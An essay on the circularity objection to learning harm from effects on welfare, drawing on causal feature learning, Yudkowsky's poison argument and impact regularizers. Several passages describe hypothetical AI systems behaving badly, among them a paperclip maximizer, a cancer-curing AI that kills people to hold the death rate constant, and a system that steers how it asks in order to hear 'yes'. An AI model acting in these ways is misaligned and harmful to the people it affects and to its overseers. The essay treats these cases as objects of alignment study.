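# Learning what harms people from its effects on their welfare: the circularity objection and the replies

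## How causal variables are learned from an effect, and the objection stated

A learner, whether a scientist or a computer program, can sort causes into kinds by observing their effects. For example, it can group foods that cause the same illness, and separate them from foods that cause none, without a prior theory of food. Causal feature learning is a statistical method that does this sorting by an exact rule. A learner might find out what harms people in the same way, by observing what raises and lowers human welfare (how well people's lives go for them) and grouping together the things that lower it. The circularity objection holds that this works only if someone has already specified what welfare is, and that specifying it is the hard part.

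### Causes, interventions and macro-variables

A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, because low air pressure produces both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that start from this contrast. Roughly, they hold that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The change must affect Y only through X, and philosophers and statisticians call such a change an intervention. Suppose a doctor gives patients a pill, and being given it makes them expect to recover, which itself helps them recover. The doctor then can't tell from their recovery whether the drug works.

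The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks interventions with the operator "do". The chance of a storm when someone sees a low barometer reading, written p(storm | barometer low), is high. The chance when someone has set the needle low by hand, written p(storm | do(barometer low)), is just the ordinary chance of a storm. The difference matters for harm too, because people in hospital fare worse than people outside, and a learner that relied only on observations might well classify hospitals as harmful.

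A macro-variable is a variable whose values each cover many detailed states. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, gives temperature and El Niño as examples. Many arrangements of gas particles have the same mean kinetic energy, and so the same temperature. El Niño is present whenever a certain region of the Pacific is more than 0.5°C warmer than normal, however the warmth is spread within the region.

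The particles make up the temperature, as pixels make up a picture, rather than causing it. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, distinguish the two relations by asking whether one thing can vary independently of the other. A cause and its effect can, at least to some extent, but what a picture shows cannot change unless at least one pixel changes. This distinction will matter when the macro-variable is welfare.

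### The equivalence rule

Take two settings of a cause, c1 and c2, and an effect E. Causal feature learning puts c1 and c2 in the same group if and only if

p(e | do(c1)) = p(e | do(c2)) for every value e of E.

In other words, bringing about c1 makes every possible outcome as likely as bringing about c2 does. The two settings are then causally equivalent with respect to E, the effect variable, which the learner uses to sort settings. Chalupka and colleagues first gave the rule for a single yes-or-no behaviour. The form above, which covers an effect with any number of values, follows Kinney and Watson's (2020) *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*.

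In a toy example of the rule, a neuron responds to pictures that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar makes the neuron more likely to fire. The vertical bar has no effect on the neuron, but a hidden condition, present half the time, both puts a vertical bar in the picture and separately makes the neuron more likely to fire. With the numbers in Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables*, an observer would see that the neuron never fires when the picture has neither bar, fires about a third of the time with a vertical bar alone, about two thirds of the time with a horizontal bar alone, and always with both. Because these four rates differ, an observer would sort the pictures into four kinds.

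If an experimenter chooses the picture, the hidden condition is still a coin toss whatever the choice, so the chance of firing is an average over its two states. That average is (0 + 1/3) / 2, or one sixth, for any picture without a horizontal bar, and (2/3 + 1) / 2, or five sixths, for any picture with one. The four groups are now two, because the vertical bar makes no difference to the chance of firing, although it did predict firing before the experimenter chose the pictures.

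No experimenter could try every picture. Chalupka and colleagues proved the Causal Coarsening Theorem, which says that, apart from exceptional cases, experimenting can merge the groups formed by observation but never split them. The learner can therefore sort the pictures by observation first and then run one experiment per group, four in the toy case. The exceptions are exceptional in the sense that they have measure zero among the possible probability distributions, and Kinney and Watson caution that the result is significant only for someone who accepts that measure as the right way to weigh the possibilities.

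Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* that if settings must have exactly equal effects to be grouped, and every setting has a different effect, the learner ends up with the list it began with. They show that groups whose members have approximately the same effects always exist. No two illnesses or jobs change a life in precisely the same way, so anyone who sorted causes by their effects on whole human lives would have to decide how much difference to ignore.

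### Cholesterol

The standard example of a badly chosen macro-variable comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. It is hypothetical, and its numbers are only illustrative. Blood carries two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, but researchers don't know about either kind and measure only total cholesterol. Each kind can be low or high, which gives four combinations. The table shows the chance of various diseases after someone sets LDL and HDL to each combination. The last column comes from a second version of the example, in which Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol.

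| LDL | HDL | Total | Heart disease | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In an example from Spirtes and Scheines, a doctor tells a patient to aim for medium total cholesterol. One diet achieves this with high HDL and leaves the patient with a 10 per cent chance of heart disease, while another achieves it with high LDL and leaves the patient with an 80 per cent chance. The instruction is ambiguous because medium total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart. Observing the population would not reveal this. In the example, a fifth of people have high HDL and two fifths have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61 per cent of those with medium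 total cholesterol have heart disease. That figure is an average across the two groups and does not match the risk from either diet. A randomised trial would do no better if all its patients followed the same regimen. It would produce one number, and Spirtes and Scheines note that nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on how the patients reached the target.

The equivalence rule applies to each column separately. For heart disease in the original version, all four numbers differ, so the rule merges nothing and total cholesterol is too coarse. Disease 1 depends on HDL alone, so the rule gives two groups, high HDL and low HDL. Disease 2 also gives two groups, but they are split by LDL. In the second version of heart disease, the rule gives three groups, which exactly match low, medium and high total cholesterol. Total cholesterol is therefore a good variable for that version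 of heart disease, but it is still a bad one for Disease 1.

So the right way to group the four blood states depends on the chosen effect. Chalupka accepts this and calls macro-variables task-specific. Sorting the winds over the Pacific by their effect on sea temperature gives classes such as westerly and easterly winds, while sorting them by their effect on average income in the United States would in general give other classes. This is convenient for studying weather and blood, because the scientist knows which effect is of interest and can measure it, but it is less convenient for studying harm.

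### Welfare and harm

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" to mean what is good for a person, as distinct from what is good in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Health is plausibly part of welfare, but not all of it. Theories of what else belongs to welfare fall into three main kinds, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

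Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences he liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while he lay plugged in and wrote nothing. Many people think that plugging in for life would be a mistake, even if the user cared only about his own welfare. Desire theorists hold that welfare is getting what one wants, which explains the mistake, since the user wanted to write a novel and has not. But Parfit raises a problem for them with the case of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure and creates a strong craving for itself every morning. If each satisfied craving counts as a gain, addiction makes a life better. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire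 they satisfy, a view that critics call élitist.

These disputes affect what a learner would count as a benefit or a harm. If the effect variable is pleasure and pain, the learner would count a lifetime on the machine among the greatest benefits. A learner that tracked the satisfaction of desires instead might count it as a harm, at least for a would-be novelist. Parfit's drug is also classified differently. It is a benefit if satisfied desires are simply added up, but a hedonist would see no gain from taking it and would expect suffering on any morning without it.

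*A Simple Analysis of Harm* starts from the idea that harming someone involves affecting her well-being for the worse. On the prominent counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. This resembles the comparison that causal feature learning needs, between what happens with the cause and what happens without it. But the account leaves "better off" undefined, and each theory of welfare defines it differently.

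### The objection in steps

Set out in full, the circularity objection runs as follows.

1. Things harm people by lowering their welfare. To learn harm from its effects is therefore to group causes by what they do to welfare.
2. Causes fall into groups only relative to an effect variable, so someone has to settle the effect variable before the learner can start.
3. Welfare is a macro-variable, and no instrument reads it off directly. To use it as the effect variable, someone must first say which conditions of a life count as the same level of welfare and which count as higher or lower.
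4. Saying so takes a standard, and the standard needs a justification. Either a further standard justifies it, which needs justifying in turn (a regress), or it rests on judgements about what harms people (a circle), or it rests on nothing further (an unexplained starting point).
5. On none of these options does the learner acquire an idea of harm that nobody put in. So a learner can learn harm from effects on welfare only if someone has already specified welfare.

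A quick reply to step 2 is that we could record everything measurable about people and let welfare emerge from the data, since in one version of the method nobody specifies the macro-level effect. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) learn the effect's groups together with the cause's. They simulated a hundred neurons shown 10,000 pictures, and did not specify which firing patterns the algorithm should look for. Half the neurons responded to horizontal bars with a joint pulse and to vertical bars with a 30-hertz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other half fell into a rhythm of their own half the time, whatever the picture. The algorithm recovered the pulse and the 30-hertz rhythm and left out the activity of the irrelevant half.

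One difficulty is that somebody still chose to record those hundred neurons, and "everything measurable about people" is also a choice, with its own omissions. The larger difficulty is that the method groups two outcomes together when they are equally likely as each other under every setting of the cause. Because this criterion doesn't depend on which outcome is better, it can put dying young and dying very old in the same class, as Kinney and Watson show. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives separate definitions for grouping values that have the same effect on later variables and grouping values that earlier variables affect in the same way. The method's central idea is still in use, and *QCC-WM* (2026) cites it as earlier work on building the macro-variables that a system needs to predict the results of actions. But prediction requires only the differences that causes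 make, while assessing welfare requires ranking those differences.

Step 3 relies on the distinction between causing something and constituting it. If hedonists are right, low welfare consists of pain rather than being caused by it, just as temperature consists of the motion of particles. An experiment can show that a drug relieves pain. But to show that relieving pain raises welfare, the experimenter would need a separate measure of welfare, and choosing one would already mean taking a side in the dispute among theories of welfare.

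A made-up case illustrates the options in step 4. A designer scores welfare by a questionnaire, and a sceptic asks why its questions are the right ones. The designer may answer that the scores agree with people's considered verdicts on their own lives, but then the sceptic will ask why those verdicts are right. The designer may instead answer that the scores fall, as they should, after bereavement, illness and the loss of a job, but this assumes a list of harms. Or the designer may simply say that the questions are the right ones, without giving a reason.

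Causal modelling also has a regress. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* argues that a high-level variable is sound when it can be grounded in a lower-level model one already trusts, says this "kind of feels like turtles all the way down", and proposes to stop at physics or computation. That seems a reasonable place to stop for cholesterol, but it is hard to see how it could be for welfare, because a complete physical description of two lives would still leave open which went better for the person living it.

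### Circular definition, circular evidence and circular design

People who call a project circular may have quite different complaints in mind, and the steps above support at least three.

The objection may be that harm and welfare are defined in terms of each other, with harm being whatever lowers welfare and welfare being the state of a person whom nothing has harmed. Someone who understood neither word would learn nothing from these definitions. Not all circularity is this bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same objection to the theories of causation described earlier, which explain causes in terms of interventions, even though an intervention is itself a kind of cause. It answers that the circularity is not a problem as long as we can identify an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. For harm, the question is likewise whether we can tell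 how smoking changes a person's welfare without already having decided that smoking is harmful.

The objection may instead be about evidence. Even if a designer has a definition that isn't circular and a measure to go with it, checking the measure would mean comparing its readings with people's actual welfare. People can only learn about actual welfare through some measure or judgement, which is open to the same doubt, so they could not detect errors that all the available measures share.

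Finally, the complaint may be that the design requires the builder to supply what the system was supposed to learn. Arbital's *Value-laden* calls a category value-laden when an agent could not reliably identify its members without knowing a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. Its example is an AI told to cure cancer without any important side effects, where which side effects are important depends on what people care about. If harm is value-laden in this sense, a learner that observes only what causes do will miss where the boundary of harm falls. Such a system need not contain a logical fault. The complaint is that the builder still has to do the work the system was meant to save, but at an earlier stage.

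A project can escape one of these complaints and still face another. A hedonist's definition of welfare does not mention harm, so it is not circular, but the hedonist still has to find out whether a given pain scale is accurate. A designer who gave the learner both a sound definition and an accurate scale would answer the complaints about definition and evidence, but the complaint about design is that this work cannot be avoided.

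### Which step each reply denies

The most common reply in practice is to use an observable proxy for welfare, such as a blood test, a report of pain or a choice. Defenders of this reply deny step 3. They argue that the effect variable only has to rise and fall with welfare closely enough for the purpose, so welfare doesn't have to be fully defined first. Doctors, for example, were sorting poisons from foods by who fell ill long before anyone had a theory of welfare.

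Other defenders reject the assumption in step 2 that the effect variable must be settled before learning starts. They would begin with a rough standard, use it to gather results, and then use the results to correct the standard, a procedure often called bootstrapping. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang uses the term epistemic iteration for this process, in which successive stages of knowledge build on and correct one another. On this view, learning what harms people can begin without a finished definition of welfare, just as sciences have often had to begin without finished definitions of what they studied.

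A third group accepts steps 1 to 4 but rejects step 5. They argue that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, and that it may stop at a judgement people have good reason to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point that hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and any other theory of welfare can rest only on reflective judgement, even if the theory draws on empirical evidence. If so, thinking about welfare normally starts from something unexplained, and a learner that started the same way would be no worse placed than philosophers are.

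## Poison: defining a substance by what it does to people

Doctors could tell poisons from foods without a theory of welfare because they sorted them by whether the patient died, which is usually easy to recognise. If people can learn any kind of harm purely from its effects, fatal poisoning looks like the best candidate. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that even in this case the sorting depends on what people value.

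### From hemlock to the state called "dead"

Nobody could tell just by examining hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water that the first two belong together. Hemlock paralyses the muscles used for breathing and cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, but both kill people. Yudkowsky therefore begins by defining a substance as fatally poisonous if and only if giving it to a person causes that person to enter a state classified as "dead". This is the equivalence rule of causal feature learning, with death as the effect variable.

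The definition needs narrowing, because a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal. Yudkowsky restricts it to substances that kill by disrupting the metabolism, in doses too small to crush or choke anyone. One reader replied that water still qualifies, since enough of it will kill, so a usable definition also has to specify a dose. None of these changes involves values. The chemistry by which a substance kills may be very complicated, but an experiment can settle whether it is a poison as long as living people are easy to tell from dead ones.

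Yudkowsky then imagines two more poisons. One destroys a kidney. The other destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves enough of the brain stem for the body to keep breathing as long as a hospital feeds it. Most people would call the kidney poison dangerous but not fatal, and many would call the brain poison fatal, even though both destroy an organ and leave a breathing body. The table shows how the sorting changes with the effect variable.

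| Substance | Breathing stops | Consciousness ends for good | An organ stops working for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain poison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney poison | No | No | Yes |
| Carrots | No | No | No |

The equivalence rule gives two groups in every column, but the line between them moves down a row from one column to the next. Further experiments would not help us choose a column, because the table already assumes that we know exactly what each substance does. According to Yudkowsky, people put the line above the kidney poison because they care much more about their brains than about a single kidney.

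A law can set the line between life and death. In the United States, the usual legal standard for brain death requires the whole brain, including the brain stem, to have stopped working irreversibly. The brain poison spares part of the brain stem, so its victim would be legally alive and the poison would not be fatal. Toxicologists can apply that standard, but someone who understands the law may still insist that the victim is dead because they think that whatever mattered about being alive has gone.

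Yudkowsky's real-life example is Terri Schiavo, a woman in Florida who lived for fifteen years after a cardiac arrest destroyed much of her brain. Her husband and her parents fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube, and she died in 2005 after doctors removed it. Part of the dispute was factual, since her parents denied that she was permanently unconscious. Yudkowsky is interested in what people would still disagree about if they all accepted the same brain scans. One side could say that she had human DNA and the other that she couldn't recognise herself in a mirror, and both could be right. Neither fact would settle whether she was still a person, or whether a substance that put her in that state had killed her, unless the two sides already agreed that it was the relevant fact. He calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws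 it.

### What a complete biology would leave open

Arbital applies the argument to poisons in general, and suggests that "poison" means something like a substance that produces low utility when a person takes it, where utility is a number for how good the outcome is. People who agree about everything vodka does to the liver and to the mood of a party may still disagree about whether to call it a poison.

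An AI could learn all of those effects by studying enough biology, but according to Arbital, it would not learn which of them matter. Two changes that look alike in a list of blood chemicals can differ in how much people care about them. If a cancer drug raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, probably nobody will mind. But if it raises serotonin by 5 per cent and this noticeably changes the patient's emotional state, most people would think that important.

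One could object that a complete biology would include human brains, so an AI that understood it could presumably predict who would call vodka a poison and who wouldn't. Arbital's definition of "value-laden" allows for this, because the AI could get the information it needs about human goals by studying people. But even if the AI predicted everyone's answer perfectly, it would still have two boundaries for "poison", one that includes vodka and one that doesn't, and the predictions wouldn't make either one the right one to use. They also wouldn't give the AI a reason to avoid poisoning anyone. According to Arbital, the AI would have to already dislike the consequences, however accurately it foresaw them.

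The low-utility definition also differs from the toxicologists' definition. A chemotherapy drug that damages healthy cells but cures the patient is toxic in their sense, but not a poison in Arbital's. Some of the disagreement over vodka may come from confusing the two senses. Experiments can show whether vodka disrupts the body at a given dose, once someone has specified which disruptions count, but whether it is bad for the drinker, all things considered, is a question about welfare.

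### Categories still have to fit the world

Zack Davis argues in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that a category must capture some of the structure in the world. If he is right, people cannot draw the boundary of "poison" wherever they like. He starts from the old habit of classing dolphins as fish. Sailors had good reason to group dolphins with salmon and sharks, because someone who had never seen a dolphin, and knew only that it belonged to this group, could correctly predict fins and a streamlined shape. He would be wrong to predict that dolphins lay eggs, as 97 per cent of known fish species do. The sailors' category and the biologists' category each capture some of the structure in the world, so both meet Davis's requirement.

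Suppose someone ignores this requirement. Things of one kind measure about 1, 2 and 3 on three scales, things of another kind measure about 2, 4 and 6, and she announces that she now treats them as a single kind. She then sees an object that measures 2 on the first scale. If she has really merged the kinds, she should expect the merged averages on the other two scales, which are 3 and 4.5 if the kinds are equally common, and she will be wrong. If she still expects 4 and 6, she has kept the old categories and changed only the words. Similarly, anyone who sincerely stopped classing cyanide as a poison would expect people to survive it. Davis allows that a manufacturer's threat to sue might be a reason not to call a pill a poison in public, but the threat has no bearing on what the pill will do to anyone who swallows it.

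On this view, values determine only which properties someone attends to, and facts about the world then determine which things go together. For example, chocolate is safe for people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog, so it belongs with carrots when substances are sorted by human survival and nearer to cyanide when they are sorted by canine survival.

Davis's argument also tempers Yudkowsky's. The line between the kidney poison and the brain poison is useful for prediction, because only patients on one side of it will talk again. But every other column in the table is useful for prediction too. Breathing, consciousness and organ function are all real features of bodies, and a category built on any of them would pass Davis's test. The test rules out gerrymandered categories but leaves several good ones, and someone still has to choose between them. This is the choice of effect variable,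 which has to come first according to the circularity objection. Davis and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than it might appear. Davis adds that once someone has made the choice, very little about the category is up to them.

### Asking a person

If the boundary depends on someone's values, that person could be asked to draw it, but Yudkowsky hints at a problem with this. He imagines an AI that learns the category "paperclip" from labelled examples, performs well on tests, and then fills the universe with paperclips the size of molecules. Its maker would have rejected these as not real paperclips, but never thought of them and so never labelled any. The maker could instead tell the AI to ask what counts as a paperclip and see whether the maker says "yes". Yudkowsky responds only by pointing at the words "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'", and leaves the reader to notice that each is another category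 whose boundary someone has to draw.

The hint is easy to fill in for poison. A question can be phrased so that a tired doctor agrees to it, and it isn't clear whether that counts as asking. A person on a drug may say "yes" to another dose. It can also be unclear who should answer for "me". Schiavo's husband and her parents would have given opposite answers, and a system that consulted both would have learned only that they disagreed.

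The regress exists in principle, but it becomes a practical problem when a system benefits from hearing "yes" and can influence how it gets that answer. A toxicologist who asks a colleague whether to record a death as a poisoning doesn't need to define "ask", because neither of them is trying to get a particular answer by other means.

Builders of AI agents have run into a more basic problem, which is getting a system to notice when it should ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes agents trained on examples of actions they must not take. None of the trained versions learned to ask on new tasks where it was unclear which contact was meant. The paper concludes, in agreement with earlier work, that agents have to learn this from positive examples, such as dialogues in which an agent requests clarification. More training may well close this gap, but asking when unsure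 is a skill that someone has to teach, with its own examples of when to be unsure.

### Limiting every side effect

Arbital proposes a way to avoid the boundary. An AI's makers could tell it to cure cancer with as few side effects as possible, and to check with a person about any that remain, instead of teaching it which side effects are important. The category of all side effects includes every important one and may be much easier to describe, just as "a library of every possible book" takes fewer words to specify than the contents of one particular book. Nobody would have to define poison, because a system that left people's blood chemistry alone would not poison them.

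Researchers have turned the idea into formulas. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

score = R − λ · d(s, b).

Here R is the reward for doing the task, s is the state the world ends up in, and b is a baseline state, often the one the world would have been in if the system had done nothing. d measures the distance between s and b, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts against the system.

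In their test case, an AI runs a chemical plant and can choose between several reactions, each with different waste products. The designers reward it for output and penalise it for the mass of waste it releases. The AI will then favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing λ, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help. If λ is high the plant stands idle, and if it is low the plant may release the toxic waste. To get the right behaviour, the designers would have to tell the AI which products are harmful, which they had hoped to avoid.

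Relative reachability is a subtler measure than mass. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, developed it to penalise an agent for cutting off states of the world that it could still have reached had it done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. But Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, describes a case that no measure of this type can settle by itself. A robot can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a pool whose water has a slightly different balance of salts. If it is just a bucket of water, anyone can refill it. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring it will take a lot of work. If it is the water from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, nothing will restore it. Almost every action is irreversible by some standard, so a robot that avoided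 every such action would never move.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna accepted most of this. She thought it was probably impossible to build a useful measure of impact that was independent of human values, but she doubted that independence was necessary. Designers could build some human preferences into the measure. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching the system human values in general. The possible advantage she saw was that the reward would have a separate part that people could inspect.

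The Arbital article *Low impact* concedes a similar point. An AI that cured cancer and wanted to change nothing else might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant. Its makers want the death rate to fall, so they must exempt the welcome consequences of a cure from the penalty on impact, and telling these from unwelcome ones may again require values. As a fallback, the system could list its largest side effects and let human operators judge them. This again relies on asking people, but it includes a method for deciding what to ask about.

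In the comments on *Low impact*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system could learn such a method by trying to predict which changes people would call problematic. Even if it never grasped "important change", it might learn "big change" and notice that, say, one big change in a hundred is important. It would then do at least as well as a system with a ready-made measure of size. Christiano preferred learning mainly because it had a better record than rules people work out by hand. Yudkowsky replied that people can check only so much. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day get through 440 items, so they would not examine a catastrophe that the system ranked 1,000th. He also expected a category learned from examples to fail on some strange case outside those examples. They disagreed about how much a system could do with a partial grasp of harm, and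 neither relied on a definition of it.

### What different views of welfare agree about

In discussing his bucket example, Armstrong said that limiting impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact. Something similar holds for poison. Suppose a healthy woman with friends and plans swallows cyanide. A hedonist would say she loses the pleasures she would have had, a desire theorist that she will never get most of what she wanted, and an objective list theorist that she misses out on knowledge and friendship. All three agree, for different reasons, that the cyanide harms her, and they would say the same of hemlock.

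The agreement doesn't hold in every case. If the woman is dying in severe pain and wants to die, a hedonist and a desire theorist may both deny that the cyanide harms her. The theories differ about vodka even in ordinary cases, because a pleasant evening counts for more on some of them than on others.

The brain poison is less of a problem than it looked, because a case can be borderline for "fatal" without being borderline for "harmful". People disagree about whether its victim is dead, but on all three theories she has lost nearly everything that made her life good for her. Someone who thinks that bodily life is valuable in itself will see a difference between her condition and death. That difference may matter a great deal when a hospital has to decide whether to go on feeding her, but it hardly matters for keeping the poison away from people.

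Some practical proposals rely on this kind of overlap. A report from Cal Poly on assessing the human impact of AI starts from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which lists what people should be able to do and be, including bodily health and freedom of affiliation. The report calls the approach "ecumenical", meaning that people can accept the list while disagreeing about what makes a good life. An assessor then chooses which capabilities are relevant to the system, which requires some of the judgement that the list avoided.

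So disputes about borderline poisons don't show that a learner needs a full theory of welfare to recognise the clear cases. People can disagree about how many grains of sand make a heap and still agree that a lorryload is one. To tell cyanide from carrots, a learner needs only one comparison, that a healthy person who goes on living is better off than one who dies, and every serious theory of welfare implies it. This weakens the circularity objection, which was framed as though welfare had to be specified completely or not at all. It doesn't refute the objection, because someone still had to give the learner that comparison.

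How useful the comparison is to a learner depends on the cases it encounters. Arbital describes programmers who train an AI to recognise people, using rocks and shoes as examples of things it may damage and three living humans as examples of things it may not. The AI later encounters a brain frozen in the hope of future revival. By most simple physical measures, the brain is closer to a rock than to any of the three humans. Anyone who knows why people care about not killing each other would at least hesitate before damaging it, but nothing in the training examples would give the AI a reason to hesitate.

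## Smoking and age at death: when causal structure alone decides which outcomes count as the same

Comparing living with dying is enough to separate cyanide from carrots, but it doesn't help when everyone dies and only the age at death differs. Kinney and Watson use an example of this kind to argue that causal feature learning can group outcomes badly, just as it can group causes badly. In the example, a person smokes Marlboro, smokes another brand or doesn't smoke, and then dies in one of four age ranges. The table gives illustrative probabilities for each age range after an intervention sets the person's habit.

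| Habit | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

### Merging early death with late death

In symbols, the method's rule for grouping effects puts two outcomes e1 and e2 together if and only if

p(e1 | do(c)) = p(e2 | do(c)) for every setting c of the cause.

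The first and last columns of the table are identical, so the rule merges dying before 50 and dying after 90 into a single outcome. Kinney and Watson object that this outcome doesn't match any meaningful scientific category, and that the two deaths are very different in practice.

The rule makes more sense for its original purpose. Chalupka and colleagues wanted to find out which features of a system respond to a cause, and two outcomes are interchangeable as evidence about the cause if they are as likely as each other whatever the cause is. Suppose equal numbers of people take up each habit and one of them dies before 50. The chance that she smoked Marlboro is 0.026 / (0.026 + 0.024 + 0.001), or about 51 per cent, and it would be the same if she had died after 90. Merging the two outcomes therefore makes no difference to an investigator who only wants to work out what she smoked, but it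 removes a distinction that probably matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to smoke.

The merger also depends on where someone drew the age boundaries. If we split the last column into 90–94 and 95 or over, with half the deaths in each, the Marlboro figure for each becomes 0.013. The rule would then merge those two columns and leave death before 50 on its own. But a designer would have no reason to redraw the boundaries without first noticing that the merger was absurd, and they couldn't tell that from the probabilities alone.

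The method has the opposite problem with causes. The original rule requires exact equality, so it treats all three smoking habits as distinct, even though the two kinds of smoker differ by at most 0.4 percentage points in any column. Non-smokers differ from both by at least 2.3 points in every column. Kinney and Watson think "smoker" and "non-smoker" would be enough for many practical purposes.

An analyst can merge the brands without using utilities. Under the approximate grouping that Huang and colleagues defend, a tolerance of half a percentage point would merge the brands and leave non-smokers separate. In practice the analyst often controls how coarse the grouping is by choosing the number of groups. When Huang and colleagues sorted participants in an American job-training study into two groups, the split depended on age and training, and education became influential only with three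 or four groups. The analyst can also use what Chalupka and colleagues call a subsidiary variable, a coarser variable that leaves out causal information of no interest. If the effect is whether someone dies at 50–69, the chance is 0.25 for each brand and 0.05 for non-smokers, so the brands merge exactly.

Neither method separates early death from late death, because a tolerance can only make more outcomes count as equal and a subsidiary variable only merges existing groups. Both also require someone to decide which differences to ignore. By the table's numbers, moving a million smokers from Marlboro to other brands would prevent 2,000 deaths before 50, so a health minister might want to count a difference between brands that a single smoker might reasonably call trivial.

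### Adding a utility function

Kinney and Watson's alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, takes an extra input. This is a utility function u(c, e), which gives a number for how much some agent values the combination of habit c and age at death e. The expected utility of a habit is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the habit makes each age at death:

EU(c) = Σ u(c, e) · p(e | do(c)), summed over every e.

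The next table gives the utilities from the example, with the expected utilities that follow from them.

| Habit | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 | 1,772.00 |
| Other brand | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 | 1,729.32 |
| No smoking | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 | 1,947.05 |

For not smoking, the calculation is (0.001 × −1,000) + (0.05 × 1,000) + (0.948 × 2,000) + (0.001 × 2,050) = 1,947.05. The agent in the example likes smoking, and likes Marlboro most, since the Marlboro figure is the highest in every column. Not smoking still has the highest total because it cuts the chance of dying before 70 from more than 27 per cent to about 5 per cent.

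The method then applies two rules:

- Two settings of the cause are equivalent if both have the highest expected utility available, or if neither does.
- Two outcomes are equivalent if they have the same utility as each other under every setting of the cause.

The first rule merges the two kinds of cigarette because neither is the agent's best option. The second rule keeps all four age ranges separate because no two columns match. For example, a Marlboro smoker's utility is −950 for death before 50 and 2,150 for death after 90.

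The brands merge because they are worse than not smoking, not because they are similar to each other. If we added drinking cyanide to the options, it would join them in the "not best" group. If we removed not smoking, perhaps because the agent is certain to smoke something, Marlboro would become the best option and the brands would separate, although nothing about tobacco would have changed. This is fine for an agent who only needs to pick the best option. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) uses a similar idea to measure the value of information, discarding every distinction that makes no difference to the optimal action. But someone who wants to learn what is harmful needs to know how bad the other options are, and a rule that groups a brand of cigarette with cyanide doesn't provide that.

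Sorting habits by their expected utility would work better. The brands are about 43 points apart and Marlboro is about 175 points below not smoking, so a learner looking for two groups would find smokers and non-smokers. The first stage of Kinney and Watson's algorithm sorts causes this way, using observational data. Experiments then establish which group is best.

Some evidence suggests that people simplify in a similar way. In *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, Kinney and Lombrozo report six studies with 2,364 participants. Other things being equal, participants preferred simpler causal models, and they were more willing to lose detail that was irrelevant to their decision. An epidemiologist does the same when she records whether people smoke but not how many cigarettes a day.

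### Two experiments

Kinney and Watson first compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated cases. The cause and the effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a hidden variable influenced both. The original algorithm merged causes −1 and 1, because each effect was as likely under one as under the other, and effects −2 and 2, because they were as likely as each other under every cause. Kinney and Watson then made up a set of utilities that gave causes −2 and 2 the same expected utility of 2.25, compared with 4.50 for −1 and 7.50 for 1, and made effects −1 and 1 equally good whatever the cause. The pragmatic algorithm used the same data but merged causes −2 and 2 and effects −1 and 1 instead.

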